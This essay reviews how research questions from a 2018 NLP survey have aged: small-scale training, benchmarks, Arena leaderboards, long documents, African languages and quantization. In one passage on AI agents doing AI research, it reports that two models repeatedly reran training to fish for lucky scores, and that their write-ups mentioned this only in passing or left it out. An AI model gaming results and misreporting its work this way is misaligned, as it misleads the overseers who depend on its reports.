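The 2025 results were mixed. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) counted 32 models in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* and found no strong link between compute and score in either track. The best entries changed the network's design or what it was trained to predict. The most popular idea, putting the training text in a helpful order, did less well. But in the Strict track, none of the best entries they list beat GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner, which the organisers had retrained as a baseline. GPT-BERT scored up to 63.0 on language tasks, against 58.4 for the winning entry. Only four participants entered that track, so this may reflect the small number of entrants rather than a lack of room for improvement. In Strict-Small, the winner beat the best baseline by one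 point, 58.3 to 57.3.

For 2026 the organisers added a track in English, Dutch and Chinese. They also folded two special tracks, one for training with images and one for learning from a teacher model, into the main ones. Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) explained in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that too few people had entered the special tracks and that none of the entries had beaten the ordinary Strict models or the image baselines.

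Two of the 2026 entries show what kind of results count as progress. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* describes a Strict model that beat GPT-2, which the organisers call a naive baseline, on eight of nine benchmarks. *Looped GPT-BERT* describes a Strict-Small model that runs its layers repeatedly instead of adding more, which saves memory more than computation. With 12 million parameters, it scored 35.4 overall, against 37.4 for a GPT-2 baseline ten times its size.

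BabyLM models also see too little text to reliably develop in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Charpentier and colleagues tried to use it for evaluation and had to give up for this reason. They cite earlier work in which the internal circuits behind the ability appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Ruder hoped people would study poorly understood abilities, including in-context learning, in small, controlled settings, and they can, but not under BabyLM's rules.

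### What survives at a larger size

The most careful test of whether small-scale gains carry over to larger models concerns optimizers, the rules for adjusting a model's parameters after each batch of training text. AdamW has been the standard for years. A series of papers had proposed replacements that supposedly trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast, but hardly any developers of large models switched. Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, tuning each optimizer's settings separately.

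Much of the claimed speedup came from weak comparisons. Several earlier papers used GPT-3's settings for AdamW, and choosing a better learning rate made a small model train twice as fast. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast. The speedup from the best of them shrank as models grew, from about 1.4 times at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. The bottom row of the table above shows a similar but shallower decline. A straight line through those two points (on logarithmic axes) would put the advantage at zero by about three billion parameters, though two points are too few for a reliable extrapolation.

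One of those optimizers, Muon, has nonetheless been used to train a very large model. It came out of the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Muon cut the contest's training time by 21% in October 2024, according to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*. The Chinese company Moonshot then used a variant to train Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. Nobody outside Moonshot knows how much the variant helped, but a company is unlikely to risk such an expensive run on an optimizer it thinks is no better than the standard one. Muon is a better example for Ruder than DPO because it changes pre-training.

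Semenov and colleagues ran a similar comparison at the same time as Wen and colleagues, but ranked two other optimizers above Muon. Wen's group suspects that the disagreement comes mostly from batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment. Semenov's group seems to have used one to eight GPUs, where small batches make sense. Wen's group used hardware equivalent to about 12 GPUs, which needed larger batches. If this explanation is right, a researcher's equipment can influence which optimizer looks best. Stopping runs early to save money is also risky, because the ranking can flip near the end of training.

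Small experiments can also measure the wrong thing. Chai (2026), in *SWE-PreTrain*, points out that researchers still choose designs for coding agents by testing small models on text full of general knowledge. He trained models from scratch only on records of coding agents at work, and judged them by how well they predicted the agents' commands and edits. A model with 22.8 million parameters, excluding word embeddings, solved 3 of 91 real programming tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while one with 905 million solved 34. The training records presumably came from much larger models, so the method still depends on them. But a university can now study agents at a size it can afford, using a measure relevant to coding work.

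### Data-constrained settings

Where data is scarce, a small experiment may address the problem at its actual scale. Ruder had in mind fields such as law and medicine, where little good text is freely available, and the many languages with hardly any text online. Some of those languages have dictionaries, undigitised books or recordings, and he wanted methods that could use them.

In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues built Machine Translation from One Book (MTOB), a benchmark for translating Kalamang, a language spoken in Indonesia by fewer than 200 people and almost absent from the web. The model's prompt contains a linguist's grammar of the language, a word list and some translated sentences, which the model uses to translate new sentences. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how many short strings of characters a translation shares with a correct one. The best model at the time scored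 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had studied the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

Google's Gemini 1.5, announced in February 2024, could process the whole book at once. Google reported that the model translated into Kalamang about as well as the human learner. In *True Zero-shot MT*, published that same month, Ruder described the result as an encouraging sign that models could learn a language from the kind of materials people use. If so, the grammars that linguists have written for hundreds of small languages would become very useful for NLP.

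Seth Aycock and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam then tested whether the models were benefiting from the book's grammatical explanations or its many translated example sentences. The models translated about as well with only the examples as with the whole book, but with only the explanations they did little better than with nothing. A small, conventional translation model fine-tuned on the example sentences also got results comparable to an LLM with the book. The explanations did help with other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The researchers published these results later in 2024 as *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*

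The encouraging reading was therefore too generous about how the models learned, at least for the models Aycock's group tested. The correction is rather good news for Ruder's wider argument, because it didn't take much compute and it gives a speaker community a practical priority, which is to collect translated sentences. Jade Abbott had also put datasets first on the 2018 panel.

### Can AI do this research itself?

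Ruder assumed that people would invent the methods, but small-scale method research also suits AI agents, because each attempt takes little compute and produces a numerical result.

AI systems are already very good at some of this work. In January 2026, a system called TTT-Discover produced a GPU program that was over 15% better than the best human versions. The engineers who had set the task said its strategy resembled that of the best humans "but executed better". Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 unassisted runs by 18 models on the optimizer version of the speedrun. The best run, by Anthropic's Fable 5, closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting point and the human record in almost nine days, with about two-fifths of the gap closed after the first day. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol closed 35.9%.

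Inventing a method is harder. Epoch AI gave the same two models a strong existing training procedure and 3,000 GPU-hours each, and asked them for a new technique that would beat that procedure. The comparison was SDPO, a recent human-invented method (unrelated to DPO) in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or could reach the internet. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that Sol, apparently by copying older methods, achieved 15% of SDPO's gain once they had allowed for its slower training. Fable 5 achieved 2%, according to the full report by Owen (2026).

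Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and Fable 5 wrote in its working that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Wen and colleagues had found a similar problem in papers by humans, where a poor baseline made the results look better.

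Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, were probably trained on text about SDPO, but they still didn't match it. Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the method without naming it. This suggests that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck as well as having them, though this is only one task and the models are changing quickly. Agents have had similar results so far on open-ended questions. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose authors then graded the output. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results.

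For now the gains are clearest when a person stays in charge. In a small pilot, the evaluation group METR randomly assigned people one of two AI models and gave them eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script. According to METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with the older Opus 4.6 got in eight. The task is the sort of efficiency work Ruder recommended to people without much compute.

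Some universities have access to the hardware for such experiments. Epoch AI's 3,000 GPU-hours would take a month on the four GPUs that a typical academic can use at once. That is a long wait for a result that someone then has to check by hand, and a company can run a hundred such attempts at the same time. Low-compute experiments were supposed to be where academics could compete. If agents get better at running them, the number of experiments a group has the compute for may matter more than it did when Ruder wrote.

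## What benchmarks show about the problems of 2018

The experiments with optimizers, BabyLM models and AI agents were all scored on benchmarks. Ruder had warned since 2021 against taking such scores at face value. Models needed more than 20 years to pass human performance on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but only one to two years on GLUE, a set of English sentence tasks from 2018. Models could also beat people on a test without solving the underlying problem. Ruder's 2021 essay *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking* gave the example of SQuAD, on which models had overtaken people although general question answering was still far off. Some tests were flawed. In SNLI, a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, but the people who wrote the items had habits that often let models answer without seeing the first sentence.

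In May 2024 Ruder added two further problems. One was contamination, where the training data includes test items. Models from the Qwen and Aquila2 families could recite items from the maths benchmarks MATH and GSM8k, and GPT models did much better on programming problems published before their training data ended than on later ones. The other problem was tuning to the test. A couple of percentage points on a famous benchmark can decide how an investor presentation goes, and developers can gain them without cheating outright by generating training data that happens to resemble the test. When GPT-4 marks the answers, a model trained on GPT-4's writing may also score well for copying its style rather than its accuracy.

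### GSM1k and Phi-2

GSM8k is a set of school maths problems that has been public since 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduces GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the same style, to find out how much models had learned from the test itself. People wrote the new problems without help from any LLM. When shown four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Others, working under a time limit, solved slightly more of the new problems than the old. A model that does clearly worse on GSM1k has therefore probably learned something specific to GSM8k besides arithmetic.

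Several Phi and Mistral models did worse. Ruder gave the drop as 10%, but the final version of the paper puts the largest at 8%. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8k items tended to have larger drops, though the relationship was loose (r² = 0.36), so memorisation is probably only part of the explanation. The strongest models hardly dropped, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that these had learned enough arithmetic for earlier exposure to make no difference. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone.

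This was awkward for Ruder, because *NLP Research in the Era of LLMs* warned about contaminated leaderboards but also praised Microsoft's Phi-2 for matching or beating models up to 25 times its size. He offered Phi-2 as evidence that better methods reduce the need for compute. Phi-2's score dropped 6% on GSM1k, so the old test had overstated its ability. But it still solved over half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has 25 times as many parameters, so Ruder's claim holds for school arithmetic. Microsoft's comparison also covered other subjects, which GSM1k doesn't test.

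GSM1k is close to what Ruder recommended that month. He wanted people to write test items from scratch and organisers to replace them regularly, as exam boards do, on the assumption that candidates have seen every past paper and will exploit any loophole. He also expected organisations to rely more on their own private tests, built for a specific use. In 2021 he had hoped for a shared collection that would drop datasets as models mastered them.

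Private tests suit a company choosing a model for itself, but they are less useful to a field that needs a common measure, because outsiders have to trust whoever wrote them. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 paper on the risks of private evaluation, counts Scale AI, the company behind GSM1k, among the private evaluators. Scale AI also sells training data to model developers. However, Zhang and colleagues promised to publish the GSM1k problems by June 2025.

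### Chatbot Arena

For comparing chatbots, Ruder defended Chatbot Arena, with reservations. Visitors to the site type a prompt, get answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, on a scale where model A beats model B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two models' ratings. A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time. Ruder granted that voters can be swayed by formatting, style or humour, that developers can exploit this, and that the range of topics is narrow. He still valued the site as an uncontaminated test because people keep writing new prompts.

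A year later Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, used records of two million of these contests to argue that a few companies had an unfair advantage. Some tested many versions of a model in private and published only the best score. Meta had 27 private versions on the site before it released Llama 4. The large companies also collected far more data from users. OpenAI received 20.4% of the total and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models combined received 29.7%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automatic test based on Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, which had models on the site, as the paper discloses. Ruder also worked at Cohere when he wrote his defence.

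Arena, as the site is now called, replied that any developer may test as many versions as the system has room for, and that it had tested nine for Cohere that year. It calculated that picking the best of 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage fades as new votes come in. For two equally good models, an 11-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 51.6%. Arena also objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so a gain there is weak evidence of a gain on the real site. Part of the dispute is over which models count as open. Arena put the share of open models at 40.9% and accused its critics of putting it at 8.8%, but the critics' figure covers only fully open-source models. Their figure is 38.6% when open-weight models are included.

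The 11 points may well be a correct estimate of the gain from luck, but a company that tests 27 versions can also learn what voters like and build more of it. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted a statement in which Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to please voters. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response did not mention the unpublished scores.

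Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, privately tested models get only a preliminary score until enough new votes arrive, and Arena publishes a list of the models it has retired. Developers may still test several versions, see the results in private and withdraw the ones they don't like. Ruder was right that fresh prompts prevent memorisation, but developers' ability to optimise for voters' tastes, a weakness he had also listed, mattered more.

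### Understanding

Kevin Gimpel gave an unusually specific definition of understanding in the 2018 survey. He said a system should form a representation of the world a text describes, including its people and objects and their goals and beliefs. Until systems did this, he wrote, all progress was in pattern matching, which he thought useful but insufficient.

Models' answers have improved greatly since 2018. Any current chatbot can explain that the person in Isabelle Augenstein's example opened the car door before getting in. But Gimpel's definition is about how a system arrives at an answer, and most benchmarks record only the answer.

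*PRELUDE* (2025) comes closer. It gives a model a book and a newly written account of a character's earlier life, and the model has to decide whether the account is consistent with the book. Nobody can look up the answer, because the account is not part of the original story. The best systems scored more than 15% below people. When human judges also read the reasoning, they found many correct answers with faulty reasons, and the gap grew to over 30%. Newer models had not been doing better on the task, at least up to August 2025.

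*Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) used another test of this kind, Flawed Fictions, in which a program inserts plot holes into stories by human writers. To spot one, a reader must remember what has happened and who knows about it. The models in that study initially scored only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. These were models the researchers could train themselves, so stronger ones may do much better.

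These results suggest that models in 2025 tracked the world of a story less reliably than their fluency implied. People also miss plot holes and give bad reasons for correct answers, so the results don't show that models merely match patterns. If models eventually pass all such tests, someone could still insist that they are only matching patterns, but that description would have no bearing on what the models can do.

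### Long documents

Many of the books and film scripts in NarrativeQA, Ruder's example from 2018, are old and widely discussed, so a modern model may know the answers from training. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using 67 recently published novels. Readers of these novels wrote 1,001 pairs of nearly identical claims, one true and one false. For the largest group of pairs, a reader needs the entire book to identify the true claim.

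Results since then point in different directions.

| Benchmark | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction.LiveBench | 36 questions about 30 stories, at various lengths | OpenAI's o3 scored 100% at 128,000 tokens |
| LongBench v2 | texts of up to 2 million words | OpenAI's o1-preview scored 57.7%, four points above people |
| Too Long, Didn't Model | plot, setting and passage of time in novels | none of seven models was reliable beyond 64,000 tokens |

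The first result comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 achieves near perfect performance on long context benchmark*, which puts 128,000 tokens at about 96,000 words, the length of an ordinary novel. According to Epoch AI, the test is meant to be harder than finding a single stated fact in a long text. It has only 36 questions, though. Humans scored only about 54% on *LongBench v2*, so a model can beat them and still get many questions wrong. *Too Long, Didn't Model* (2026) required models to summarise the plot and work out how much time had passed in the story. Those tasks probably depend on more of the book than a question about one event does, which would explain why models can do very well on one test and fail the other. All of these models have since been superseded.

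Reading a whole novel is no longer the obstacle it was for recurrent networks, but models still had trouble reliably remembering all of it in the latest of these tests. *LongBench Pro* (2026) compared 46 models and found that training specifically for long texts helped more than adding parameters. That fits Ruder's 2019 preference for better models over more data, though such training also involves adding more long texts.

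Ruder was less accurate in guessing that models trained to predict the next paragraph or chapter of a book would need too many examples to learn anything useful. In a sense, every LLM now learns this way, one token at a time. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* describes how Gurung and Lapata (2025) tried something close to the original idea. Their model writes a plan for the next chapter, and its reward depends on how much the plan raises the probability of the author's actual chapter. But this model was already pre-trained. Ruder was thinking of learning useful representations from the task itself, and for that purpose his worry about the number of examples was reasonable.

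### Low-resource languages

Scarce data was the most common theme in the survey, and it is still a problem. The most recent overview is the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), written for Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages. It includes scores on AfroBench-Lite, which covers seven tasks in 14 African languages. The gap column is the English score minus the African average.

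| Model | English | African average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 80.6 | 43.5 | 37.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.5 | 52.6 | 26.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7 | 66.5 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.0 | 67.0 | 14.0 |

These models are much older than the report, which came out in October 2026, so today's models would probably score higher. The two Gemma models are the most informative pair because progress on African languages between them didn't take a bigger model. Both are open-weight and the same size, yet the average score for African languages rose nine points from one version to the next, while the English score stayed the same.

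GPT-4.1 recognised what a user wants nearly as well in African languages as in English (84.4 against 87.8), but the gap was wider in maths (59.9 against 82.4). Its score for translation into African languages was lower still, at 47.3. The 14 languages are among the better documented of Africa's more than 2,000. All African languages together make up less than 0.5% of the documents in FineWeb2, a large collection of non-English web text used for training.

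*Where Are We?* (2025) found similar gaps across 30 African-language datasets and traced them to national language policies, which influence how much text exists in each language. Collecting web text in a language also requires recognising that language, and *AfroScope* (2026) found that general-purpose LLMs can't replace dedicated tools for identifying African languages.

Bernardt Duvenhage's hope for one universal language model has largely come true, since the best scores come from general models rather than separate tools for each language. His proviso that someone would have to find the data has largely held too, which is why Jade Abbott's emphasis on datasets looks right.

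Ruder worked on related problems at Cohere. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote, studies models that answer in the wrong language. An Arabic speaker, for example, may get a reply entirely in English, or one that switches halfway through. The researchers collected 7,100 prompts covering 15 languages and counted a reply as correct only if an automatic language detector found every line in the right language.

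Llama 3 70B passed only 46% of the time when people wrote in the language they wanted back, and it never passed in Korean. Llama 3.1, released a few months later, passed 99% of the time. GPT-4o passed 98.9% of the time, but only 92.4% when the prompt was in English and asked for a reply in another language. Cohere's own updated Command R+ did best on that harder version, with 95.4%. Llama's quick improvement suggests that the problem had persisted more because developers neglected it than because they couldn't solve it. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) supports this with its finding that a small Llama 3 model often switched to English, while a version with multilingual fine-tuning did so less.

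The second Cohere study concerned quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its parameters less precisely. The simplest method picks a step size

Δ = max|W| / (2^(N−1) − 1)

where max|W| is the largest parameter in a matrix, ignoring its sign, and N is the number of bits. It then rounds every parameter to the nearest multiple of Δ. At four bits only 15 values are left, and a single very large parameter makes the steps so coarse that many small ones become zero. Better methods therefore use a separate step size for each small group of parameters.

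Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, compressed a 103-billion-parameter Cohere model this way. Its automatic scores in Japanese fell by 1.7%, but human raters put the drop at 16.0%. In French the figures were 0.3% and 16.6%. Compression can make a model's replies noticeably worse without changing its multiple-choice answers or the language it replies in, which may explain much of the difference. Automatic scores fell more in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet.

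People in places with little computing power are the most likely to need compressed models, and many of them speak low-resource languages. But the human raters judged only English, Spanish, French, Korean and Japanese, with 150 prompts per language in each of two sets, so the harm to African languages is unknown. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) based the more reassuring conclusion in its title on automatic scores alone. It acknowledges that human raters might have noticed more, so it doesn't contradict the Cohere result. Ruder has continued to address measurement, with a talk on estimating translation quality at the Workshop on Multilingual and Multicultural Evaluation in March 2026.

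### Reasoning

Ruder's December 2023 essay said that LLMs often made things up and struggled to produce executable code or plans. That was fair at the time but is now out of date. Ruby on Rails (2026), the website of a popular web application framework, reported in September that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had succeeded in 58 of 63 attempts at 21 coding tasks. It solved 20 tasks at least once, typically in about five minutes, and the 63 attempts cost $75 in total. A much smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, reached 76%. On planning, Fable 5 had worked on the NanoGPT speedrun for almost nine days without help.

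Models have improved even faster at mathematics. In "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026), Benjamin Todd reports that models had reached 94% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems, by September 2026.

Ruder's remedy has held up better than his diagnosis. He suggested connecting models to external tools and gave the example of Parsel, which splits a programming task into small functions and runs each one to check it. Coding agents now routinely run their own code and use the errors to correct it. He also wanted models to offer users several solutions and take cultural differences into account, which is harder to score because there is no single right answer.

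### How other survey answers aged

George Dahl wanted "steering wheels" for text generators, so that a person could give high-level instructions about what to write or how to edit a passage, even if only in simplified or restricted language. People now give such instructions in their own words, though the language-confusion results show that even a plain request to reply in Turkish could still fail in 2024. Dahl also asked for benchmarks that understate progress rather than overstate it, a request that looks more justified after GSM1k. His third request, still unmet, was for an interactive procedure to prove that a system had captured everything important in a passage, which would help settle Gimpel's question.

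Richard Socher named multitask learning as the next frontier, and a single model now handles nearly every task in the field. Maletšabisa Molapo asked whether it was time to move on from recurrent networks, and the field has since done so. Augenstein was cautiously interested in graph-based recurrent networks, but little came of them. Mikel Artetxe thought things would be easier if researchers could turn everything into competitions with a score. Researchers have more or less done this, and the Arena dispute is one consequence.

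Yoshua Bengio's claim that text would not be enough without work on world models is the hardest to judge. As a forecast of what text-trained models could do, it was wrong. Models trained overwhelmingly on text write, translate and program well, and nobody had to build a separate world model first. However, many leading systems also learn from images and from trial and error on problems with checkable answers, so they don't test what text alone can do. If they acquired a world model during training, Bengio could still be right that intelligence needs one, but his advice to stop expecting text to provide it would still be wrong.
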